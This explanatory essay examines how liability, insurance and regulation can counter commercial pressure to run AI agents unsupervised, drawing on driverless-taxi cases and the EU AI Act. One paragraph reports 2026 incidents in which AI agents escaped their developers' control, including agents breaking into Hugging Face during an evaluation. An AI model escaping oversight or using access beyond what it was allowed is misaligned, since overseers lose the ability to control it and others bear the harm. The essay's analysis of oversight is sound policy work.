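# Liability, Insurance and Regulation as Counterweights to the Incentives for AI Autonomy

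## Why competition favours unsupervised AI, and what could make it unprofitable

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running software or making payments, to complete a task. The company that builds the system is its developer, and the company or person that puts it to use is its deployer. A deployer can have someone approve the agent's actions or watch closely enough to stop them in time. An agent working without either kind of oversight is unsupervised. Supervision costs wages and slows the work. Some AI risk researchers expect competition to push companies into dropping supervision, even in work where a mistake does serious harm, unless someone deliberately prevents that.

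Liability, insurance and regulation can counteract the incentive to run AI unsupervised. Courts can order a company to pay for harm that its agent caused. Insurers can charge more to cover an unsupervised agent, or refuse to cover it. Regulators can require a person to stay in control. Any such cost or rule is a counterweight if it lowers the profit from unsupervised operation, whatever its motive. Most of the people who impose these costs are concerned with injured customers and unpaid claims rather than AI catastrophe. Whether their work counts as deliberate prevention is a separate question.

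### The competition argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the argument to companies. Rigorous safety procedures slow firms down, so those that follow them risk losing the market to firms that do not, and even firms that want to take more care come under pressure to keep up. The same holds for staffing. An agent that does a job faster and more cheaply than a person gives its deployer an advantage, and a company that refuses to use one ends up like a clothing maker with manual looms. Hendrycks and colleagues expect strong pressure to replace people, give AI systems more control and reduce human oversight, even where everyone would be better off if all firms held back.

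For the review of an agent's work, the steps are:

1. A person who checks the work costs money, and the agent may stand idle while it waits for an answer.
2. A deployer that stops checking can charge less or deliver sooner.
3. Customers see the price and the delivery date. They rarely see the extra risk, and some of it falls on people who are not customers at all.
4. Deployers that still check lose business until they stop checking too.

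Much of this depends on step 3, because if customers could see the risk and bore all of it themselves, they would pay the careful firm extra for checked work.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the argument with industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and delivered it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show competition reducing safety, though neither company removed human supervision from an automated system. A jury held Ford responsible for the Pinto only after people had died, and the prospect of damages changes a design only if the company takes it seriously beforehand.

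A later version puts more weight on the length of the task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the second depends on human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. Early AI products spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds. On longer tasks with higher stakes, checking becomes the scarce resource, and the paper concludes that unverified deployment becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gain while hidden risk builds up elsewhere. The paper also expects the supply of good reviewers to shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learned to judge the work, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements.

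This is a theoretical model, and longer tasks make human review both more expensive and more useful. A long-horizon task takes an agent many steps over hours, days or longer. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each of 200 steps, the review takes nearly seven hours. But if each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one across the 200 steps is 18%. The argument that competition favours unsupervised AI holds only if the cost of review grows faster than its benefit to the firm. Catalini and colleagues think it will, and they expect a growing range of long tasks that cost almost nothing to automate and that nobody can feasibly verify.

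### The view that ordinary friction keeps people in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a different outcome in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could absorb them. New methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products each move on their own timescale, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They foresee people and organisations holding most of the control, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of people's work. They think this outcome would not require drastic policy.

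These critics of the competition argument do not expect a person to approve every action. They argue that in most settings such review either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is the same point the competition argument makes. But they say that approving everything is one extreme form of oversight, and that firms will develop others that cost less.

The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, cites aviation and self-driving cars as evidence that market incentives can favour safety when it is clear who caused the harm and the law has settled who is liable. It gives social media as a counterexample. Hendrycks and colleagues use an aircraft maker as evidence for the opposite view. Both can be right, since clear responsibility may keep an industry safe overall without stopping every firm in it from cutting corners.

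Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in September 2026, after several incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they acknowledged that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They now argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. This is a sizeable concession, because the companies that failed to take the precautions were among those that knew the technology best. The incidents are less informative about ordinary commercial use, because the most prominent one, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation, with no paying customer to lose or customer contract to breach.

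Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the main claim in the November restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also think some friction does harm, such as public resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On this view, keeping a person in the loop where the machine does better adds cost without benefit.

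Legal duties that slow the decline of human oversight may not stop it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a law article, accepts that company directors' duties may require some human monitoring of an AI system. But it argues that whether human oversight survives depends on whether people remain competitive at the task, including monitoring itself. From that perspective, it concludes, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

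The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest, because they name some of the same counterweights. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the forces that limit AI's impact. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation and legal liability for AI developers. The camps differ over whether the existing counterweights are strong enough, and the answer depends on how the AI is used. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian, for example, exposes its operator to very different costs from an agent that drafts a bad marketing email.

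### Working unsupervised, working for a long time, and pursuing distant goals

Discussions of autonomous AI often conflate three properties that can occur separately: working unsupervised, performing long-horizon tasks, and pursuing distant goals. A spam filter works unsupervised for years, but it handles one message at a time. An agent that spends three days moving a company's records to a new database performs a long-horizon task, but an engineer may approve every step, and the agent's goal ends when the records have moved. A system has a distant goal if it chooses its actions to bring about an outcome far in the future. An agent that plans for its owner's market share in ten years has such a goal, even if it asks permission each morning.

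The distinction matters because fears that an AI system will gather power or resist shutdown mostly concern distant goals, since more resources and time make almost any distant outcome easier to reach. Liability and insurance mainly affect supervision. They can make a deployer put a person back in charge of a three-day task without shortening the task.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a usable scale for supervision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the role left for the user.

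| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and works over long periods |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or a consequential action needs sign-off |
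| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can shut the agent down, with no other control |

Level 5 is unsupervised unless someone follows the logs closely enough to use the off-switch in time. Level 4 is harder to classify because only listed actions need approval. All other actions run unsupervised, and Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged approver may rubber-stamp the listed ones. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent can operate at level 2 with no human involved. Long tasks appear at both level 3 and level 5, which confirms that duration and supervision are separate. The scale does not measure how distant an agent's goals are.

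Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that stops to consult its user before each action. If liability, insurance or regulation makes unsupervised operation more expensive, companies can therefore add supervision instead of using weaker agents. Feng and colleagues also propose third-party certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An insurer or a regulator could check whether a deployer stays within that level.

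### Negligence, strict liability, insurance and control rules

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done differently. In a 1947 formula, the American judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as reasonable when it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A deployer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its agent fails.

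Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, though in product law they must still show that the product was defective. A strictly liable company pays for failures that happen despite its care, so it has a reason to weigh precautions that no court would have thought to require.

Insurance moves the loss from the deployer to an insurer in return for a premium. If every deployer pays the same premium, insurance weakens the deterrent effect of liability, because the insurer pays for the failures of deployers that skip review. The deterrent returns if the insurer charges those deployers more or excludes their losses from the policy.

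Control rules require human oversight, so that a person can understand, correct or stop a system. A regulator can enforce these rules before anyone suffers harm, but a company can comply on paper without giving the overseer the time, information and authority that meaningful oversight requires. A digest article from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology calls it a false premise that the person can intervene. It describes a simulated fire in 2016 in which every participant followed a robot that had already malfunctioned, instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a further worry, that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

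### When dropping review pays

These instruments all feed into one comparison. Dropping review pays when

cost of review > share of the harm the firm must pay × harm × added probability of failure.

The added probability is the failure rate without review minus the failure rate with it. The share is included because firms seldom pay for all the harm they cause. Victims may not find out which company's agent harmed them, a contract may cap what they can claim, and a company may have too few assets to pay. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider notes that people harmed by unsafe AI products have very few legal options.

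**Example – An agent with a $50,000 failure**

A deployer runs an agent on a task where human review costs $40 and a failure does $50,000 of harm. The agent fails in 0.2% of tasks without review and in 0.05% with it, so dropping review saves $40 per task but adds $75 of expected harm.

If the deployer must pay for all of the harm, review is worthwhile because it costs $40 and saves $75. If the deployer pays for only 30%, review saves it $22.50, which is less than the cost. If a better agent fails in only 0.1% of tasks without review, and the rate with review stays at 0.05%, review prevents only $25 of harm. It then costs more than it saves even if the deployer pays for all of the harm.

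| Case | Total cost with review | Total cost without review | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears all the harm | $65.00 | $100.00 | Review |
| Firm bears 30% | $47.50 | $30.00 | No review |
| Better agent, firm bears all the harm | $65.00 | $50.00 | No review |

The totals add the cost of review to the expected harm that the firm pays for. In the first case, competition favours the careful firm, which can undercut a careless rival by up to $35 a task. In the second, the careless firm has a $17.50 advantage, while the people who bear the other 70% of the harm lose $52.50. The careful firm regains the advantage once the deployer's share of the harm exceeds about 53% ($40 divided by $75). A legal reform that raised the share from 10% to 40% would therefore cost this deployer money without changing its decision.

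In the third case, expected harm without review has halved, so unsupervised operation is safer than before, but ordinary damages no longer make review worth its cost. Each failure would have to cost the deployer more than $80,000, well above the harm actually done, before review saved money again. The amount the deployer saves by dropping review also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, the deployer of the better agent saves $15 a task. Under negligence, it could argue that reasonable care does not include a $40 check that prevents $25 of harm. If the court agreed, the deployer would owe nothing for the failures and would save the whole $40. Whether dropping review is a problem in this case depends on whether $50,000 covers the worst harm the agent could do.

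A published model has the same shape. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) works with single decisions inside a task. Let c_A be the cost of a decision that the agent takes alone, c_H the higher cost of one that it passes to a person, and λ the penalty for each error the agent makes on its own. The expected cost of a case is then

c_A × (all decisions) + (c_H − c_A) × (decisions passed to a person) + λ × (errors the agent makes alone).

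Passing fewer decisions to people shrinks the second term and tends to raise the third. Stronger liability amounts to a larger λ.

The benefit of review is less fixed than it looks in the example. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, that current agents give overseers few means to do the job, and that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. Suppose a tired reviewer cuts the original failure rate from 0.2% to only 0.15%. The benefit of review then drops from $75 to $25, and even a deployer that pays for all the harm would save money by ending review. Better agents also reduce the benefit of review, but unlike poor review, they make people safer.

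The other factor is the burden of review. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied users of an agent called OpenClaw and found that they did not complain about checks before or after a run. One user kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and left the rest to the agent. Approvals in the middle of a run caused more trouble. One user's computer kept asking permission for steps the user had already authorised, and another user had to keep a browser window open to approve each step by hand. These are individual accounts and don't show what a company would pay its reviewers, but they suggest that much of the burden comes from interruption. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes designing agents to carry on with any work that does not depend on the action awaiting approval. Without a measure like this, the delays give organisations a reason to cut back oversight.

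If such measures cut the cost of review from $40 to $20, review would be worth its cost in all three cases in the table. Cheap review by a second AI system would also be worth its cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. It also would not put a person in control.

A control rule adds a separate cost to the comparison. The deployer that pays for 30% of the harm gains $17.50 a task by dropping review. If a regulator caught one unreviewed task in a hundred, it would have to fine the deployer more than $1,750 each time to make dropping review unprofitable. Better detection would allow a smaller fine. But if the regulator accepts approval without real review, the deployer can avoid the fine by paying someone very little to click "approve", without reducing the failure rate.

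### Less profitable or loss-making

The comparison shows which way of working earns more, but not whether unsupervised operation loses money. A counterweight can make review the more profitable choice while still leaving unsupervised operation profitable. Suppose the deployer in the first case earns $150 a task before paying for review or harm. It keeps $85 with review and $50 without. If it earned only $90, it would keep $25 with review and lose $10 without.

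A deployer with unlimited reviewers will choose review at either price. The price affects its choice when reviewers are scarce, as Catalini and colleagues expect them to be. Suppose the deployer can review 1,000 tasks a month but has customers for 5,000. At $150 a task, it will review 1,000 and run the other 4,000 unsupervised, because it still makes $50 on each. At $90, it will turn down the other 4,000 tasks.

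## Driverless cars without a safety driver

Driverless taxis are the fullest test so far of whether permits, liability and insurance can keep a person in charge of a machine, because all three applied while companies removed the safety driver, an employee who sat behind the wheel ready to take over. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic, supervision costs $2 a mile. A company saves that money when it removes the driver, just as a deployer saves money when it stops reviewing an AI agent's work.

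The car industry grades automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose levels differ from the five levels for AI agents above. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute funded by US car insurers, explains the SAE levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the car does part of the driving and a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervision. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a Level 4 taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Remote staff can help a Waymo car that gets stuck, but they do not watch it closely enough to brake for a pedestrian, so the cars run unsupervised.

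### Permits and proof of funds in California

In California, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened these rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules, also requires the company to design the car so that it cannot drive itself outside the roads and conditions named in the permit application.

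The mileage rule barely reduces the profit from removing the driver. At $2 a mile, 50,000 supervised miles cost $100,000 in wages. That distance is also too short to show much about safety. By the benchmark that Waymo uses, human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same crash rate would have about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Regulation therefore relies mostly on the safety case and on the DMV's power to take the permit away.

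California also requires a company to show that it can pay damages. The testing rules in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* set the amount at $5 million, and the company can show this with an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. This keeps a small company from being unable to pay what a court awards, at least for an ordinary crash. But the deployment rules require the same kinds of proof whether or not the car needs a driver inside, so removing the driver makes this requirement more expensive only if an insurer charges more.

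The 2026 rules also let the state impose penalties short of suspension. The DMV can restrict how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. Companies can avoid much of this regulation by starting in another state. At least 26 others allow testing under less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*.

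### Who answers for the car in Britain

A taxi company that removes its safety driver can still be sued. For privately owned cars, lawmakers have to decide how far the owner sitting in the car is responsible. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" if they are in a position to control the car but an authorised self-driving feature is doing the driving. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. The trade publication MOVEMNT describes the main limit on this immunity: if the car issues a demand to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

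Responsibility for how the car drives moves to a company. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator. If the car can travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it, according to the law firm SHMA. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. That is a higher standard than average human driving, because people sometimes drive tired, drunk or distracted.

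Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident, including the manufacturer. One compulsory policy covers both the driver and anyone the car injures, so a victim does not have to find out whether the software or the person was at fault. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* confirms that the 2018 Act will continue to cover civil claims.

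These rules make companies pay for more of the harm, but they also make a self-driving car easier to sell. A buyer who could still be prosecuted for the car's mistakes would have to keep watching the road, so would gain little from the technology. The British law removes that reason to watch by granting immunity from such prosecution. Its effect on companies is still a prediction, because the statute book lists the immunity as not yet in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

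### How Cruise lost its permits and its funding

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and had a much worse crash record there. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared several kinds of driving in the city.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
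|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139.0 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with a safety driver | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.5 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 0.3 | 63.9 |

The comparison with human drivers is unreliable. Self-driving companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, and Cruise published figures of 36 and 51 crashes per million miles for human ride-hail drivers, much higher than Uber's. Cruise's rates are also based on only about 44 crashes. But Waymo reported under the same rules in the same city, and its rate was about a quarter of Cruise's. Cruise kept its driverless permits with this record until one accident changed the regulator's view.

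On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver might not have avoided the impact, but would probably have known not to drive on.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the full recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had hampered the playback, and that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

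On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Under its remaining permit, Cruise could still test its cars, but only with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

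The fines that followed were small. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle federal prosecutors' charge that it had filed a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services. The total was about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. The collision was probably only part of the cause, since General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and Cruise had been making heavy losses before it happened. But Cruise had spent more than a year without driverless permits in its main market while Waymo expanded there, which made further spending harder to justify.

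### The Tesla verdict and the driver who was not watching

Tesla lost in court over a crash even though its car, unlike Cruise's, had a driver whose job was to supervise it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. When he bent down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo as they stood beside a parked SUV. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025.

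The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla says that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own compensatory share, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say that the limit is three times all the compensatory damages, which would leave the award unchanged (Michigan Public, 2025).

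In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, and the company appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups, joined by a trade association of property and casualty insurers, also filed a brief supporting Tesla (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*). In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending.

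McGee, the human supervisor, carried two-thirds of the responsibility, so about $86 million of the compensatory damages did not fall on Tesla. Had nobody been at the wheel, Tesla could not have shared those damages with a driver. Tesla was still liable for the rest, including the much larger punitive award. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous, that drivers' attention fades, and that many of them trust the technology too much. A company that relies on such a supervisor can lose much of the safety benefit of supervision and still owe damages when the supervisor fails.

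The verdict did less damage to Tesla than the permit suspension did to Cruise. Even the full $243 million is about a quarter of one percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue. A company that a court orders to pay for a crash can keep selling the same cars, but the DMV's order stopped Cruise's driverless service.

### Waymo's record on claims and crashes

Waymo and Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), studied the liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes how the companies used claims as a stand-in for at-fault crashes. They compared Waymo with human drivers using Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26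 over the same distance.

The researchers also compared the driverless cars with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that had safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The driverless cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The gap barely narrowed, so being newer explains little of the driverless cars' advantage.

Both companies had a stake in the result, since Waymo was studying its own product and Swiss Re stands to gain business if insurers come to cover driverless cars. There were also few claims, but the gap is too wide to be luck. With two injury claims, Waymo's true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as seven, which is still far below 26. It is harder to know how much of the gap comes from better driving. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. Waymo's cars also record their collisions in detail,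 which may discourage weak claims that a human driver would have trouble disproving.

Newer studies count crashes instead of claims. For its July 2026 study, IIHS took the crashes that companies reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that no reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo publishes a running comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault.

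| Study | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| | | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

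IIHS and Waymo report similar results for injury crashes, although they used different methods and periods. Their results for individual cities look further apart. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that Level 4 cars were seldom the main cause of the crashes they were in, which fits the low number of liability claims. None of these results covers other companies. IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because, unlike Waymo, they do not volunteer their driverless mileage.

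### Why full liability can still favour an empty driver's seat

A taxi company bears most of the cost of the crashes it causes if it owns its fleet, drives it with its own software and has to prove that it can pay damages. The argument that liability preserves human oversight should be strongest for such a company. But safety drivers on the 25.3 million miles in the claims study would have cost about $51 million at $2 a mile. Even if they had prevented all 11 claims, the average claim would have had to cost about $4.6 million to justify their wages, and few claims for dented cars and ordinary injuries cost that much.

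Very large verdicts do not change this result much. At the same rate, the $243 million verdict against Tesla equals the cost of safety drivers for about 122 million miles. Waymo had driven more than twice that distance by June 2026, so two verdicts of that size would have cost it less than safety drivers on every mile.

The claims study compares Waymo's software with ordinary human drivers, but a company deciding whether to keep its safety drivers needs to know how much safer they make the same software, and there is much less evidence on that. Waymo's earlier test driving, more than 35 million miles with a specialist at the wheel, also produced significantly fewer claims than ordinary driving. In Chen and Shladover's figures, Waymo's driverless cars crashed about as often as self-driving cars with a safety driver, but the supervised cars came from several companies and included software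 still in development. The low claims therefore show that a safety driver could not have prevented enough claims to be worth the wages, but they do not prove that removing the driver made the cars safer.

The optimists in the debate over competition cite self-driving cars as a case where clear liability makes safety profitable. Waymo's record supports them on safety. It gives less support to their expectation that people will keep most of the control, because the profitable way to make these cars safe did not involve a human driver.

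Insurance has done less than liability to encourage this so far. In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), NAMIC, a US insurers' association, says that its members cannot set different rates for automated and human-driven miles until they have credible data on how often automated cars crash, how severe and expensive the crashes are, and what causes them. But a company that insures itself, as California allows, gets the savings from fewer claims immediately.

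Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, shows why insurers find the data thin. When an insurer has only a short record for a group of customers, it combines that record with the average for a larger group. The weight on the group's own record is

Z = w / (w + K),

where w is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and K is larger when the group's results vary a lot by chance or when groups differ little from one another. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Phoenix had the longest record, about 47 million miles, with 2.9 crashes per million. The average for the four cities was 5.6. Phoenix's own record still received a weight of only 0.46, which gave an estimate of 4.4. Austin's received 0.12. For a hypothetical new service in Miami, Jang's model gave a range from 0.05 to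 11.3 crashes per million miles. An insurer could hardly set a competitive price from that.

Liability gives a company reason to remove the safety driver when it can count the losses its cars cause and a driver would prevent few of them. The main danger for the company is an accident that makes the regulator stop trusting it. Cruise's accident was serious, but much of the regulator's loss of trust came from the company's silence about its car dragging a pedestrian. A company can reduce this risk by disclosing accidents fully and quickly, without putting a safety driver back in the car.

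### Long office and research tasks

Much of this depends on features of driving that office work lacks. Driving can be measured in miles, and US companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the federal government. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to read crash descriptions one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Office work has no unit comparable to the mile, since a one-page memo and a three-day database migration each count as one task. Most companies also do not know how often their employees make serious mistakes in either.

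A deployer could measure the error rate by auditing finished tasks, but this takes a lot of work when serious errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of tasks contain a serious error, an auditor would have to check about 6,000 tasks and find none. If a long research task takes a day to check, one person would need about 24 years. The results would also go out of date. Jang points out that each software release changes the risk an insurer covers, and replacing the model behind an office agent does the same.

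People notice a car crash at once, but they may not notice for months that an agent misread a column in a cost forecast, and by then the company may have built a factory based on that forecast. A low number of complaints also does not mean a low number of errors, because fewer suppliers complain when an agent overpays their invoices than when it underpays them.

Even when someone finds an error, its cause can be hard to trace. California requires a driverless car to record its sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, and investigators can usually tell from this who hit whom. An office agent can keep a more complete log, with every file it opened and every command it ran, but the log doesn't show which step was wrong. A bad assumption at step 12 of a research task may look reasonable until step 180, and by then the client's instructions, a faulty data source and a colleague's edits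 may all have contributed to the result.

Liability gives a deployer little reason to keep a human reviewer to catch errors that nobody else would find or trace to the AI agent, even if the agent makes more mistakes than the people it replaced. The deployer then removes the reviewer, as Waymo removed its safety drivers, but without evidence like Waymo's that the system is safe.

Cruise needed permits to operate, and its driverless service ended because the regulator could withdraw them. Most companies need no permit to let an agent write market research or reorganise a database, so this threat is also mostly absent. An accountant or lawyer who relies on an agent can lose their licence, and any company can lose a client, but these penalties also depend on someone discovering the agent's mistake.

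The driving evidence applies best to short, repetitive tasks whose results someone already checks. If a company reconciles its card refunds every night, it can count an agent's mistakes, put a dollar value on them and compare them with those of its staff. If the agent does better, liability will probably favour letting it run unsupervised, and there may be little reason to object. The evidence applies least to long research tasks, because their errors are hard to count and may surface only after the client has acted on the results.

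The Tesla verdict has a more direct parallel in office work, where a reviewer who approves a three-day task after skimming the summary resembles a driver looking for a phone. If a court reasoned as the Miami jury did, it could hold the reviewer mostly responsible for a serious error and still make the company pay for relying on that kind of review.

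## Human control requirements in the EU AI Act and US share trading

The European Union and the United States have different rules for controlling automated systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted for stockbrokers in 2010, lets software place trades without anyone's approval but requires automated limits on what it can do.

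### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
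- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Overseers must have these abilities, but Article 14 does not specify how often they must use them. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent could probably run for three days without anyone approving its actions and still comply, as long as someone understood it, monitored it and could stop it. The clause on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy formally, since a developer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual.

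Article 14 requires human confirmation before an action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Public authorities in those fields are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could exclude many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover.

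Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the developer must specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. A regulator could reply that the measures belong in the instructions, which the deployer must follow. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to complex oversight arrangements.

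Failing to meet Article 14 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*.

### Agents outside the rule, and the delay

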